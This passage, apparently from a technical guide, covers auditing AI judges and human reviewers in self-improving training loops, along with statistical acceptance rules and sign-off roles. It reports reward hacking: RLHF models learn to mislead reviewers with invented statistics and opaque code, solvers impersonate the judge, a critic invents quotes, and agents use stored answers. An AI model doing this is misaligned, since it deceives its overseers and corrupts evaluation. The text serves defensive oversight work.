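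Choi and colleagues made a similar comparison with real models. Eight models judged one another's answers on two multiple-choice benchmarks, giving 56 judge-solver pairs on each. On the text benchmark, MMLU-Pro, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairs. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, it did so in none. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where the judge reduced the labels needed by about 31%. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many labels as not using it. GPT-5.5 answered 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right nearly as often.

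Those results overstate how useful the judges are in one respect, because Choi and colleagues assumed that a developer could obtain the ideal mix of correct and wrong answers without labelling extras. The comparison also used the pass-rate correction, which understates the judges' usefulness. Tuned prediction-powered inference should save at least a few labels in most of the pairs, though with small samples the uncertainty in λ can cancel the gain.

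Judges also cost money to run. For the six favourable pairs, Choi and colleagues calculated how much a human label had to cost before using the judge saved money. The break-even price was 9 cents for the best pair and $21.55 for the worst.

### The limit on savings

When the judge is no more capable than the solver, no method of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of records. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that the share of labels a judge can save is at most the squared correlation between its verdicts and the true ones. They also proved that this squared correlation can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least 50% of the time but no more often than the solver's answers.

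The proof applies when verdicts are either right or wrong, items are sampled at random, and estimates are correct on average. In tests on real benchmarks, the number of labels needed fell by more than half only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the solver, the limit is less strict, and the developer might need only a quarter of the labels.

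The halving limit doesn't apply to many self-improvement loops, because the solver is right less than half the time on tasks at the edge of its ability. The judge may still save little in these loops. Zhou's judge was right on 48% of its verdicts and the solver on 21% of the problems, so the limit doesn't apply, but the correlation calculated from the published rates allows a saving of only 8% before training and less than 1% afterwards.

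A blind-solving judge falls outside the conditions in the other direction. On the same problems, it made so few mistakes that it would reduce the number of labels needed to roughly a tenth. Dorner and colleagues mention this exception, for tasks that are much easier to judge than to do. The developer can find out which case applies by calculating the correlation on each round's audit labels.

### Looking at the results after every round

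A 95% interval misses the true value one time in 20. If a developer calculates a separate interval after each of five rounds, the chance that at least one misses is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A miss could make a sound loop seem faulty or hide a fault in the round that mattered.

When the number of rounds is known, the audit can correct for it by using wider intervals. Over five rounds, 99% intervals keep the chance of any miss below 5%. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.58, so a 5-point margin takes 664 labels a round. With 385 labels, the margin is 6.6 points.

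If a developer watches the labels arrive and stops as soon as the result looks clear, an ordinary confidence interval will miss the true value more often than its stated error rate. Choosing which records to label based on earlier labels can also make the interval unreliable. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most prediction-powered methods assume the sampling doesn't depend on the labels already collected.

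Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, developed an audit that allows both:

1. Several cheap judges score each record as it arrives.
2. A program uses those scores and the earlier human labels to set the chance that a person will check the record. The chance never falls below a fixed minimum, and a random number settles the matter.
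3. Each human label counts in inverse proportion to that chance. A record with a 10% chance of selection stands for ten records, and one with a 50% chance stands for two.
4. For every possible value of the true rate, the program keeps an imaginary stake and bets against that value. If the value is right, the bets gain nothing on average, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever growing twentyfold. The program drops each value against which the stake has grown that much, and the values left form the interval.

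The 5% covers the whole history of the bets, so the developer can look at the results after every label and stop at any time. The method also keeps to a label budget by adjusting each record's chance of being selected for human review so that, for example, people check 20% of the records in the long run.

In one simulation, the researchers reversed how all three judges responded to a hidden feature on about 8% of the records, so that the judges all failed together. The intervals still contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level requires. Bad judges make the audit less efficient, but the intervals remain valid because records are selected at random for human checks, and every record has some chance of selection even if all the judges approve of it.

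Sending people the records on which the judges disagreed also worked poorly, requiring noticeably more labels than checking records at random. The rule that worked best checked records more often when their human labels were hard to predict, and it needed about 10% fewer labels than random checking. Disagreement does not reliably identify those records, because judges can disagree about a record whose label is easy to predict from their scores and agree on one whose label is close to a coin toss.

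An audit that can stop at any time needs more human labels than one with a sample size fixed in advance. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, Gao and colleagues needed about 870 labels to estimate one model's agreement with people to within about 5 points. The next-best method of the same kind needed 1,100. Analyzing a random sample once, at a planned size, would have taken about 360 labels, without any judge.

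The method also assumes that the records keep coming from the same source and that human labels contain no errors. Training changes the solver, and therefore the source, so the developer would have to start a new interval each round. Within a round, the method is suitable when labels are expensive and the audit may give a clear answer early. For a loop with a fixed schedule, separate samples with 99% intervals are simpler and usually cheaper.

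### A plan for five rounds

An example loop has 8,000 tasks in each round and several answers to each task. A reviewer needs about six minutes per label and costs $50 an hour, so each label costs about $5. The review time and hourly rate are assumptions, and the developer should replace them after timing a small trial.

| Part of the audit | Labels per round | Labels in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
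| Random draw, one answer per task | 385 | 1,925 | $9,625 |
| Second reviewer on a random fifth of that draw | 77 | 385 | $1,925 |
| Targeted draw from groups with warning signs | 100 | 500 | $2,500 |
| 200 holdout tasks, answered once by two people | – | 400 | $2,000 |
| Total | 562 | 3,210 | $16,050 |

Each round takes about 56 hours of reviewing, which five people can finish in a day and a half. The judge costs far less, at $64 for 64,000 verdicts, based on the tenth of a cent per verdict in the *Autorubric* run. Using specialists who need half an hour per answer and charge $100 an hour would raise the total cost of the human labels to about $160,000.

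The developer draws the sample before the update so that the results can arrive before the weights change. A program compares the solver's answers to the 200 holdout tasks with the stored answers, so the developer can repeat that test without further labels.

With invented results, the record after five rounds might look like this:

| Round | Judge's pass rate | Correct in the random draw | Share correct | Judge–truth gap |
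|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 281 of 385 | 73% | 7 points |
| 2 | 84% | 285 of 385 | 74% | 10 points |
| 3 | 88% | 277 of 385 | 72% | 16 points |
| 4 | 91% | 270 of 385 | 70% | 21 points |
| 5 | 93% | 254 of 385 | 66% | 27 points |

The growth in the gap is detectable earlier than the fall in accuracy. By round 3 the gap has grown by 9 points since the start, just enough to be significant at the 99% level. Even in round 5, accuracy is only 7 points below its round 1 level, which is within the margin of error of about 8.5 points. A developer who measured the judge's sensitivity (0.95) and specificity (0.60) only in round 1, and kept using those values to correct the pass rate, would have estimated accuracy in round 5 at 96%.

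Prediction-powered inference can narrow these intervals without extra labels. In round 1, it would reduce the ordinary 95% margin from 4.4 points to about 3.6. Using it to order fewer labels would be risky, because the developer has to fix the sample size before finding out whether the judge is still reliable.

A smaller audit still gives some protection. With 97 random labels a round, the five draws cost $2,425 and each has a margin of error of about 10 points. That is too coarse to detect the change between rounds 1 and 3 in the table, but it would easily have revealed the inflated pass rate in Zhou's loop, where the judge's figure was 51 points too high before training began.

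## What human reviewers miss and how they can be helped

An audit's accuracy figure is the share of answers that reviewers marked correct. It is close to the solver's true accuracy only if the reviewers make few mistakes or the wrong answers they accept happen to balance the correct ones they reject. Choi and colleagues show that the formula for a judge's pass rate also applies to people, so reviewers' mistakes bias an audit in the same way that a judge's mistakes bias its pass rate.

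Suppose half of a solver's answers are correct, and reviewers accept 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. They will mark 60% of the answers correct. If training then makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that reviewers accept 48% of them, they will mark 69% correct, and the audit will show a gain of 9 percentage points even though no more of the solver's answers are correct.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

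In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured almost exactly that rise when students checked a model's programs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on scores that stand in for people's approval.

In the study's reading task, 35 freelancers saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

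The training rewards were modeled on what reviewers do. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on earlier reviewers' verdicts and another on the general preferences in Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
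|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reviewers' verdicts | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed after training. Reviewers put no less effort into checking the trained models' work, and the students spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds against 540). The reading model had learned to invent statistics and to argue for wrong answers without contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so students relied on tests they wrote themselves, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

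The experiment has serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passages. The solver saw so little of them during training that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. Training also truncated about a third of the programming problems. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading experiments with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but they did not repeat the tests on people.

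Ordinary RLHF therefore probably misleads people less than the table suggests. But the table shows what real reviewers accepted, and in a self-improvement loop the judge often can't tell whether an answer is right. Wen and colleagues' reading task is more like that situation than like well-run RLHF.

In another RLHF experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that more than 80% of answers got the evaluators' top rating after training, and that misleading language also became more common. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. The simultaneous rise in ratings and misleading language doesn't establish that one caused the other.

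### Time, skill and a verdict already on the screen

Lack of time probably explains some of the mistakes in the reading task. A passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,700 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but the reviewers had only three minutes.

More time is not enough if the subject is too difficult for the reviewer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI model was usually but not always right. Its answers were correct 75% of the time. In the first study, 192 people made a guess and then questioned the model, spending about seven minutes on each problem. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. In the second, freelancers read the model's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and reached 74% accuracy. People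 in both studies would have done slightly better by copying the model every time. The online research also made the freelancers more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

A reviewer who copied the model's answers would have matched its accuracy and caught none of its errors, so overall accuracy is as poor a measure of a reviewer as it is of a judge.

How much people defer to an AI assistant depends on what they see. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked factual claims with an AI assistant's help. When they saw its verdict with its reasoning or stated confidence, they did worse on the cases it got wrong than they did without help. They showed no such over-reliance when they saw only the evidence it had found or only search results.

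Similar losses appear in many other settings. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Recchia and colleagues add that the two together did better than either alone when people were more skilled than the AI at the task. This suggests developers should choose reviewers who can do the task themselves. Otherwise, as *READY or Not* warns, mandatory human review can give false assurance.

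Tired reviewers are likely to defer more to the model, since earlier research cited by Recchia and colleagues found that people trust a machine's output more readily under mental load. Reviewers could easily tire in an audit with 56 hours of reviewing per round.

Asking reviewers to explain their labels does not solve this. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice. In 200 cases, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91% of these swaps. One person chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the other response as "specific and accurate", even though it called Lucifer a planet.

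The page did not show the two responses side by side, and reviewers can more easily lose track of which of two similar responses they preferred than of whether they marked a sum correct. Even so, reviewers are unlikely to notice if faulty software stores the opposite of their label, as happened in Wahi's contract-review system. Model developers may not notice either, since a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of its training labels.

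### Critiques and debate

A reviewer who can't find an error in a model's answer may still recognise it when someone points it out. Developers can have a model critique the answer. They can also have two models debate, each defending a different answer, while a person or a weaker model decides between them.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, using weaker models in place of human reviewers. Debate led to more accurate decisions than a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When the debaters could quote from an article that the weaker model couldn't see, debate was also more accurate than letting the weaker model answer alone, but on the other questions it had little or no such advantage.

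The single adviser in these experiments matters because it resembles normal review, in which a person reads one answer and the case for it. When the adviser could choose which side to argue, the weaker model believed the adviser just as often when it was wrong as when it was right. The weaker model was much better at spotting a wrong choice when the adviser had an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people relied on a single adviser, many of their errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

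Debate has since helped people too. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. In one group, each person read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead had a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The gain from debate is real, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

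Model judges benefited less consistently. With no planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. But in an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy after a debate, and models playing the part of similar people reached 78.5%. The models may have scored higher because they know more about COVID-19 than the people they imitated, so this result doesn't show that they can safely replace people on questions where the models' own knowledge is wrong.

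The reviewer's job was also easier in these experiments than it would be in a training loop, because one of the two answers was always correct and one debater always had to defend it. In a loop, both the solver's answer and the alternative can be wrong. And if both debaters are copies of the same model, neither will mention a fact that the model doesn't know.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested critiques during training. A Gemini model solved maths problems, and a weaker, frozen Gemini judge decided whether each answer was right. In one version, the solver model also acted as a critic and argued that the answer was wrong. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r.

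Without the critic, the judge got steadily worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's answers contained text impersonating someone else, such as the judge. With the critic, the judge's performance held up for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on correct answers gave a solver accuracy of 77.3%.

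When the critic could write at any length, it won nearly every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long text, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. Late in training, it rarely said that an answer was right, even when instructed to. With an even weaker judge, it invented quotations. A reviewer therefore can't treat a critique alone as evidence of an error. A critique helps when it points to a particular line or source that the reviewer can check.

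Nobody has shown that this result applies to human reviewers. Kenton and colleagues caution that the gap between two similar models may differ in kind from the gap between people and a more capable AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### Smaller parts, tools and sources

Splitting an answer into parts may not make it easier to check. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, half of the 106 freelancers got a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its own answer. For a Lojban translation, the list included questions about the exact meaning of each disputed word. For every wrong answer, experts thought at least one question on the list was likely to lead towards the right answer. Yet people with the lists scored 73%, and people without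 them scored 74%.

Kenton and colleagues also tried making their solver write its answers in short numbered steps, without a critic. The solver's accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary answers and then fell quickly. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics, so splitting an answer into steps after the solver has finished it might still work.

If the model that solved a task also splits it into parts for review, it can leave out the step it got wrong. A person who splits the task before seeing the answer avoids this, but the reviewer's small errors still add up. A reviewer who judges each of ten independent parts correctly 97% of the time will get all ten right only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). The parts may also all be correct but omit something essential, such as a drug interaction.

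Tools and sources can reveal errors that the judge misses, but only if people use them well. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs, but they tended to write simple tests, which the programs passed. A stronger set-up would give reviewers tests that someone wrote before seeing the program, or show them the source passage itself instead of quotes the solver selected. If a model chooses the search terms or passages, its blind spots can still affect what reviewers see.

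### Every checker needs a checker

One objection to all these aids is that if reviewers check the judge and specialists check the reviewers, somebody must also check the specialists. Correcting an audit for the reviewers' mistakes raises the same problem, because the developer needs to know how often reviewers accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Measuring those rates requires a set of answers whose correctness someone has already settled, and that person may have been wrong. If the rates are unknown, one label per answer can't determine the solver's accuracy, however many answers the reviewers label.

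The next check in the chain can be a different kind of check instead of a better expert. Two mathematicians can settle a dispute with a calculator, which needs no more expertise than they have and gives a result that doesn't depend on who argues better. Where such a check is possible, it is the best answer to the regress. But somebody still has to decide what to calculate or test, and that decision can be wrong. In the programming experiment, the computer ran the students' tests correctly, but the tests were too simple.

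Checking an answer can take less skill than finding it, which also helps reviewers. That advantage disappears when a reviewer finds a faulty step but has to say whether the final answer is right. A wrong step can still lead to a correct answer, so the reviewer may have to solve the whole problem. Kenton and colleagues note that their maths judge had this problem. Asking reviewers to judge the reasoning as well as the answer would make better use of the advantage.

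Mathematicians have proved that debate can extend this advantage, so that a judge with limited computing power can supervise much more complex work. The proofs assume that training has taught the debaters to play the game as well as possible. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes further work on arguments with hidden flaws. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adds that the human's role in the proofs differs from that of someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer, so the proofs don't guarantee anything about an ordinary review.

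Random sampling reduces how much reviewers have to check, but it does not correct errors they share. If every reviewer accepts the same persuasive mistake, increasing the sample from 400 to 10,000 will only narrow the margin of error around the same wrong result.

In practice the regress can stop at answers the developer can confirm with a program, a measurement or a reliable record. The developer can measure reviewers' error rates on those answers. As with a judge, though, the rates may not hold for other kinds of task or later rounds. Pu and colleagues warn that changes to the improvement procedure may also invalidate earlier checks.

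### Running the review

A review of one answer can follow these steps:

1. The reviewer sees the task and its sources, but not the solver's answer, the judge's verdict or anyone else's label. They write their own answer or, for open-ended work, list what a good answer must contain.
2. They read the solver's answer and mark it "correct", "wrong" or "cannot tell", pointing to the line or source that decided it. The software then shows them the stored label next to the answer, so that they can catch a recording error.
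3. A second reviewer does the same separately.
4. A more skilled third reviewer decides the cases where the first two disagree, without seeing their labels until the end. They also get a random selection of the cases where the first two agreed.
5. Reviewers see critiques or the judge's verdict only after their first labels are final. If someone then changes their mind, the software stores the new label separately.

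The third reviewer needs to see some cases on which the first two agreed, because two people, like two judges, can accept the same persuasive wrong answer. A third reviewer who sees only disagreements would never see those cases.

Combining reviewers' separate labels also seems to work better than having reviewers discuss them. When Carro and colleagues combined people's independent votes after a debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when they weighted the votes by confidence. People who instead discussed the debate in small groups did not improve, with 63.0% correct before the discussion and 62.2% after.

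To measure how accurate the reviewers are, the developer mixes in answers already known to be right or wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends seeding known faults to measure how many of them reviewers catch and to keep reviewers in the habit of checking. The wrong answers should come from the solver's latest round, because crude planted mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are. An outside check should prove that each of these answers is wrong. The developer also needs to include known correct answers, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every fault.

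The developer can then correct the audit's figure in the same way as a judge's pass rate. In the example at the start, reviewers marked 69% of the answers correct. They now accept 90% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones, so the corrected figure is 50%, which is the true share. Before training, they accepted 30% of wrong answers. Correcting with the rates from that time would give 65%, so each round needs new known cases.

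The following records, several of them adapted from *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, can show when a review is failing:

| Record | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Known wrong answers caught, by reviewer and time of day | The rate falls late in a session or from one round to the next |
| Time spent on each answer | Reviewers take less time than a competent person needs, or keep running out of time |
| Disagreement between reviewers' first labels and the judge | There is almost none, although the judge's measured error rate is well above zero |
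| Agreed labels that the third reviewer overturns | The overturned cases have something in common |
| Answers marked "cannot tell" | There are none on very hard tasks, or the share grows each round |

Reviewers need to be allowed to answer "cannot tell." Wen and colleagues designed their reviewers' pay to discourage them from reporting 50% confidence, which may have led some to give a verdict when they were unsure. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people were right 61% of the time after a debate, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Leaving out uncertain labels can make the remaining ones more reliable, but it also leaves many answers unjudged.

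Reviewers' confidence is a less reliable sign that they are right once training has made a model's answers more persuasive. In Wen and colleagues' study, reviewers marked more wrong answers to reading questions as correct with 100% confidence after the model was trained with RLHF. The cases with known answers should therefore include some that past reviewers were sure about and got wrong.

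## Who may change the judge, accept a round and stop the loop

An audit can show that a judge has become unreliable, but the loop keeps training on the judge's verdicts until someone intervenes. Before the first round, the developer should decide who may change the judge, who may accept a new version of the solver and who may halt training. If one model proposes a change, grades it and installs it, no separate check can catch a grading mistake before it affects the next version.

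### Separate roles in Wahi's system

Wahi describes PROCTOR, a production system that divides these powers among four roles. PROCTOR improves the written instructions of models that review contracts and code, without changing any weights. This is the project in which an optimiser deleted correct tax rules and padded explanations with terms the judge scored highly.

| Role | Job | Limit |
|---|---|---|
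| Critic | Works out why test cases failed | May not suggest new wording |
| Optimiser | Drafts a small change to the instructions | Can't run tests or apply the change |
| Teacher | Grades the draft, for example on whether it would work on new cases | Can't write or apply a change |
| Orchestrator | Runs the tests, keeps the records and applies changes | May apply only what has passed the fixed checks and the teacher |

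Diagnosis and drafting are separate jobs because a model that does both may produce an unfounded diagnosis to support a change it was already likely to propose. Only the orchestrator can open files or run anything. The other three receive only what it sends them and keep no memory between iterations.

A proposed change goes through three steps:

1. A program applies fixed checks. It rejects a change that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits, tells the reviewing model to open files or run commands, or breaks the required format. The limit on edits rises to five if the critic has asked for a restructuring.
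2. The teacher grades the text of the change. Its approval can't overturn a rejection by the fixed checks.
3. The orchestrator applies the change and reruns the tests. It keeps the change if the pass rate on the training cases is at least as high as before. If the rate has dropped, the optimiser gets up to three attempts at a repair, after which the orchestrator restores the last good version.

This order also saves money. In one run with 100 test cases, the critic, optimiser and teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while the tests used about 45 million. The fixed checks cost almost nothing, so it makes sense to reject a change at that stage if possible.

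Dividing the work limits the damage any one model can do, but all the roles use models from the same family, so their mistakes may still be related.

### Thirteen rejections in about fifty iterations

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 iterations across ten test sets.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the reviewing model to use files or commands | 3 |
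| Too many new examples | 2 |
| A placeholder had replaced the scoring rubric | 1 |
| A model passed an impossible test case | 1 |

The first row is the best evidence against relying on the teacher. The teacher had approved all six changes, and all had passed the fixed checks, yet one cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The teacher reads a change without seeing how it performs, so only the rerun could reveal such failures.

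The other rows are less impressive than they look. In the two cases of too many examples, the optimiser may have been following its instructions, which allowed three examples while the check allowed only one. The placeholder entry is stranger, because elsewhere in the paper Wahi writes that an early version of the system promoted that prompt as its best candidate and that "only human audit caught it".

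That prompt won because the scoring program filled in a 3 for every unreadable rating. Counting those ratings as failed tests would have prevented this. The failure came from a fixed rule and didn't require persuading a model. Someone has to review fixed rules too, because they can be badly chosen even though no argument can change their results.

Wahi doesn't compare PROCTOR with the same loop without its safeguards, so we can't tell from the 13 rejections how much the safeguards improved the final prompts. In the 100-case run, the safeguards rejected nothing, which Wahi calls the ordinary case.

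### Small holdouts and impossible cases

PROCTOR sets aside some test cases at the start and never shows them to the critic, optimiser or teacher. The orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate on this holdout and raises a warning if the training score rises while the holdout score doesn't.

Most of the ten test sets had fewer than 20 cases, too few for Wahi to set any aside as a holdout. Most of the existing holdouts had four to eight cases, so a single case moved the score by 12 to 25 percentage points. Wahi defends a claim of general improvement for only one set, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. But the held-out gain was only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could move a result by one. That holdout would have revealed a severe failure, but it is weak evidence of a modest gain.

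Wahi plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone trusts it. Agents with access to stored answers had scored 100%, while a clean rerun gave 68.1%. Because the check looks for the result of cheating and doesn't depend on the method, it can catch tricks that nobody foresaw. A model could evade it by failing the planted case on purpose, though Wahi hasn't seen one do so.

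Wahi has no fixed check for a judge that ranks faults badly. In one case, a contract contained a stray semicolon and an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal. The reviewing model flagged the term, but the judge failed the model for not flagging the semicolon. A second problem, also unsolved, is that the teacher is itself a model judge, and it reads text that another model wrote to pass its review. Each rejection gives the optimiser more information about what the teacher will accept, so a draft that passes on the third attempt may be better or may only suit the teacher better.

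### Why a higher score is weak grounds for accepting a change

PROCTOR keeps a change if the pass rate doesn't fall. Many self-improving systems use a similar rule, and it lets through changes that scored well by luck. Suppose two versions are equally good, and there are ten test problems that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The new version will be right on six or more of those ten 38% of the time. A loop that tries dozens of changes will regularly accept useless ones.

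*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often this happens. Small Qwen models solved maths problems while another model suggested edits to their instructions. The usual rule accepted any edit that raised the score on 40 problems, and the paper then tested whether accepted edits helped on 120 separate problems. When one large improvement was available, the rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30% to 42% of them didn't help. When no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random, it accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them didn't help. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

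PACE replaces the rule with a series of bets, like those in the audit that can stop at any time. Both versions answer the same problems, and the program ignores any that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, on each remaining problem, bets half the current stake that the new version got it right. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The new version replaces the old one if the stake reaches 20.

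Eight wins in a row bring the stake above 20, because 1.5⁸ is 25.6. With one loss, it takes ten wins. If the new version is no better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the program checks.

When the large improvement was available, PACE accepted the edit that produced it, and no other, in every run. In one comparison, it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. The edit was easy to spot because it raised accuracy by 57 to 74 points. When ZayxShawn reduced the available gain to about 18 points, PACE achieved 14 of those points on average.

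PACE would do worse with small gains. If each bet is half the stake, a new version has to win about 63% of the problems on which it and the old version differ before its stake tends to grow. A version that wins 60% is better than the old one, but PACE would usually reject it, however many problems it answered. Smaller bets would fix this but would require more test problems.

### Error budgets over many attempts

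PACE's 5% applies to each attempt separately. If a loop tries 50 useless changes, and each has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set one limit for the whole run. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Their method, SGM, asks for statistical evidence instead of a proof, and every attempt uses up part of a fixed error budget, whether or not it succeeds. With a total budget of δ, attempt number k can receive

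αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

These shares never add up to more than δ, even if the loop runs forever. If the developer knows the number of attempts in advance, equal shares also work. The table applies both methods to a total budget of 5% and shows how many wins in a row PACE's bets would need at each level.

| Rule | Attempt 1 | Attempt 10 | Attempt 50 | Chance of accepting any useless change in 50 attempts |
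|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every attempt | 5% (8 wins) | 5% (8 wins) | 5% (8 wins) | up to 92% if independent |
| Equal shares | 0.1% (18 wins) | 0.1% (18 wins) | 0.1% (18 wins) | at most 5% |
| Falling shares | 2.5% (10 wins) | 0.045% (19 wins) | 0.002% (27 wins) | at most 5% |

The extra certainty requires more evaluations and can block real improvements. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a quick screening test alone let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. SGM let none through in 2,000 runs but needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change at 5%, without an overall budget, also let none through and needed fewer evaluations than SGM. In four other simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with an error from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%, but the systems ended up worse because SGM rejected more real improvements. Nearly all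 the errors the budget prevented were changes that neither helped nor harmed the system.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a middle course, TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad and lets the developer tolerate a small loss. Averaged over the paper's tests, 2.78% of the changes TRUST accepted were inferior, compared with 45.59% under the usual rule, and it finished with higher scores than PACE or SGM. ZayxShawn had found an earlier method of this family so cautious that it sometimes missed the one real improvement, so a method's details affect how well it works. TRUST's guarantee depends on an assumption about how much reusing the same test problems inflates the scores.

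Most of these experiments changed prompts or settings. Wu and colleagues also tested SGM on an image classifier, where training changed the weights. The first new version gained 11.9 points over its predecessor on 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the rule accepted it. The second gained 0.4 points on the images used to choose it but lost 0.02 points on fresh comparisons, and the rule rejected it.

A weight-training loop with five rounds makes only five such decisions, so a 5% total risk of wrongly accepting a round allows 1% for each. Suppose the holdout has 200 tasks. If the new solver gets 30 tasks right that the old one got wrong, and gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, luck would produce a result at least that good 0.4% of the time, so the round passes. With 25 gained and 15 lost, the figure is 8%, so the round fails even though the score rose five points. Developers who expect small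 gains need a larger holdout or a rule like TRUST's that tolerates small losses.

None of these methods can detect a wrong score. The inflated pass rate in Zhou's experiment would easily satisfy any of them if the judge supplied the scores. The acceptance test therefore has to use stored answers, program runs or human labels.

Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator, the test data and the budget record outside the part of the system that the loop may change, so the loop may propose a new evaluator but never install it. A new evaluator needs its own validation, and restarting the run must not reset the count of attempts.

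### A decision table

The rules below assume three people. A training lead runs the loop and proposes accepting each round. An audit lead controls the holdout and the human labels and doesn't report to the training lead. A senior owner is responsible for the finished model. In a small team, one person could be both training lead and owner, but the audit lead should be someone else.

| Audit result | Decision | Who signs |
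|---|---|---|
| The solver passes the holdout test, the judge–truth gap is within its limit and no alarm has gone off | Continue with the new solver | Training lead and audit lead |
| The holdout result is too uncertain to pass | Keep the old solver, and add labels only if the plan allows it | Audit lead |
| Reviewers miss too many known wrong answers, or stored labels differ from what they entered | Relabel before deciding anything else | Audit lead |
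| The judge–truth gap or the judge's false-positive rate exceeds its limit | Replace the judge, test the new one against human labels and rescore saved answers | Audit lead, but not if they built the new judge |
| The solver is less accurate than the last accepted version, or has a serious new fault | Roll back to that version | Training lead and audit lead |
| An impossible task passes, records are missing, or a person or model has altered the judge, the holdout or the monitoring without permission | Stop and preserve the records | Anyone may stop the loop, and only the senior owner may restart it |
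| Two rounds in a row end with a new judge or a rollback | Stop and reconsider whether the tasks suit a model judge | Senior owner |

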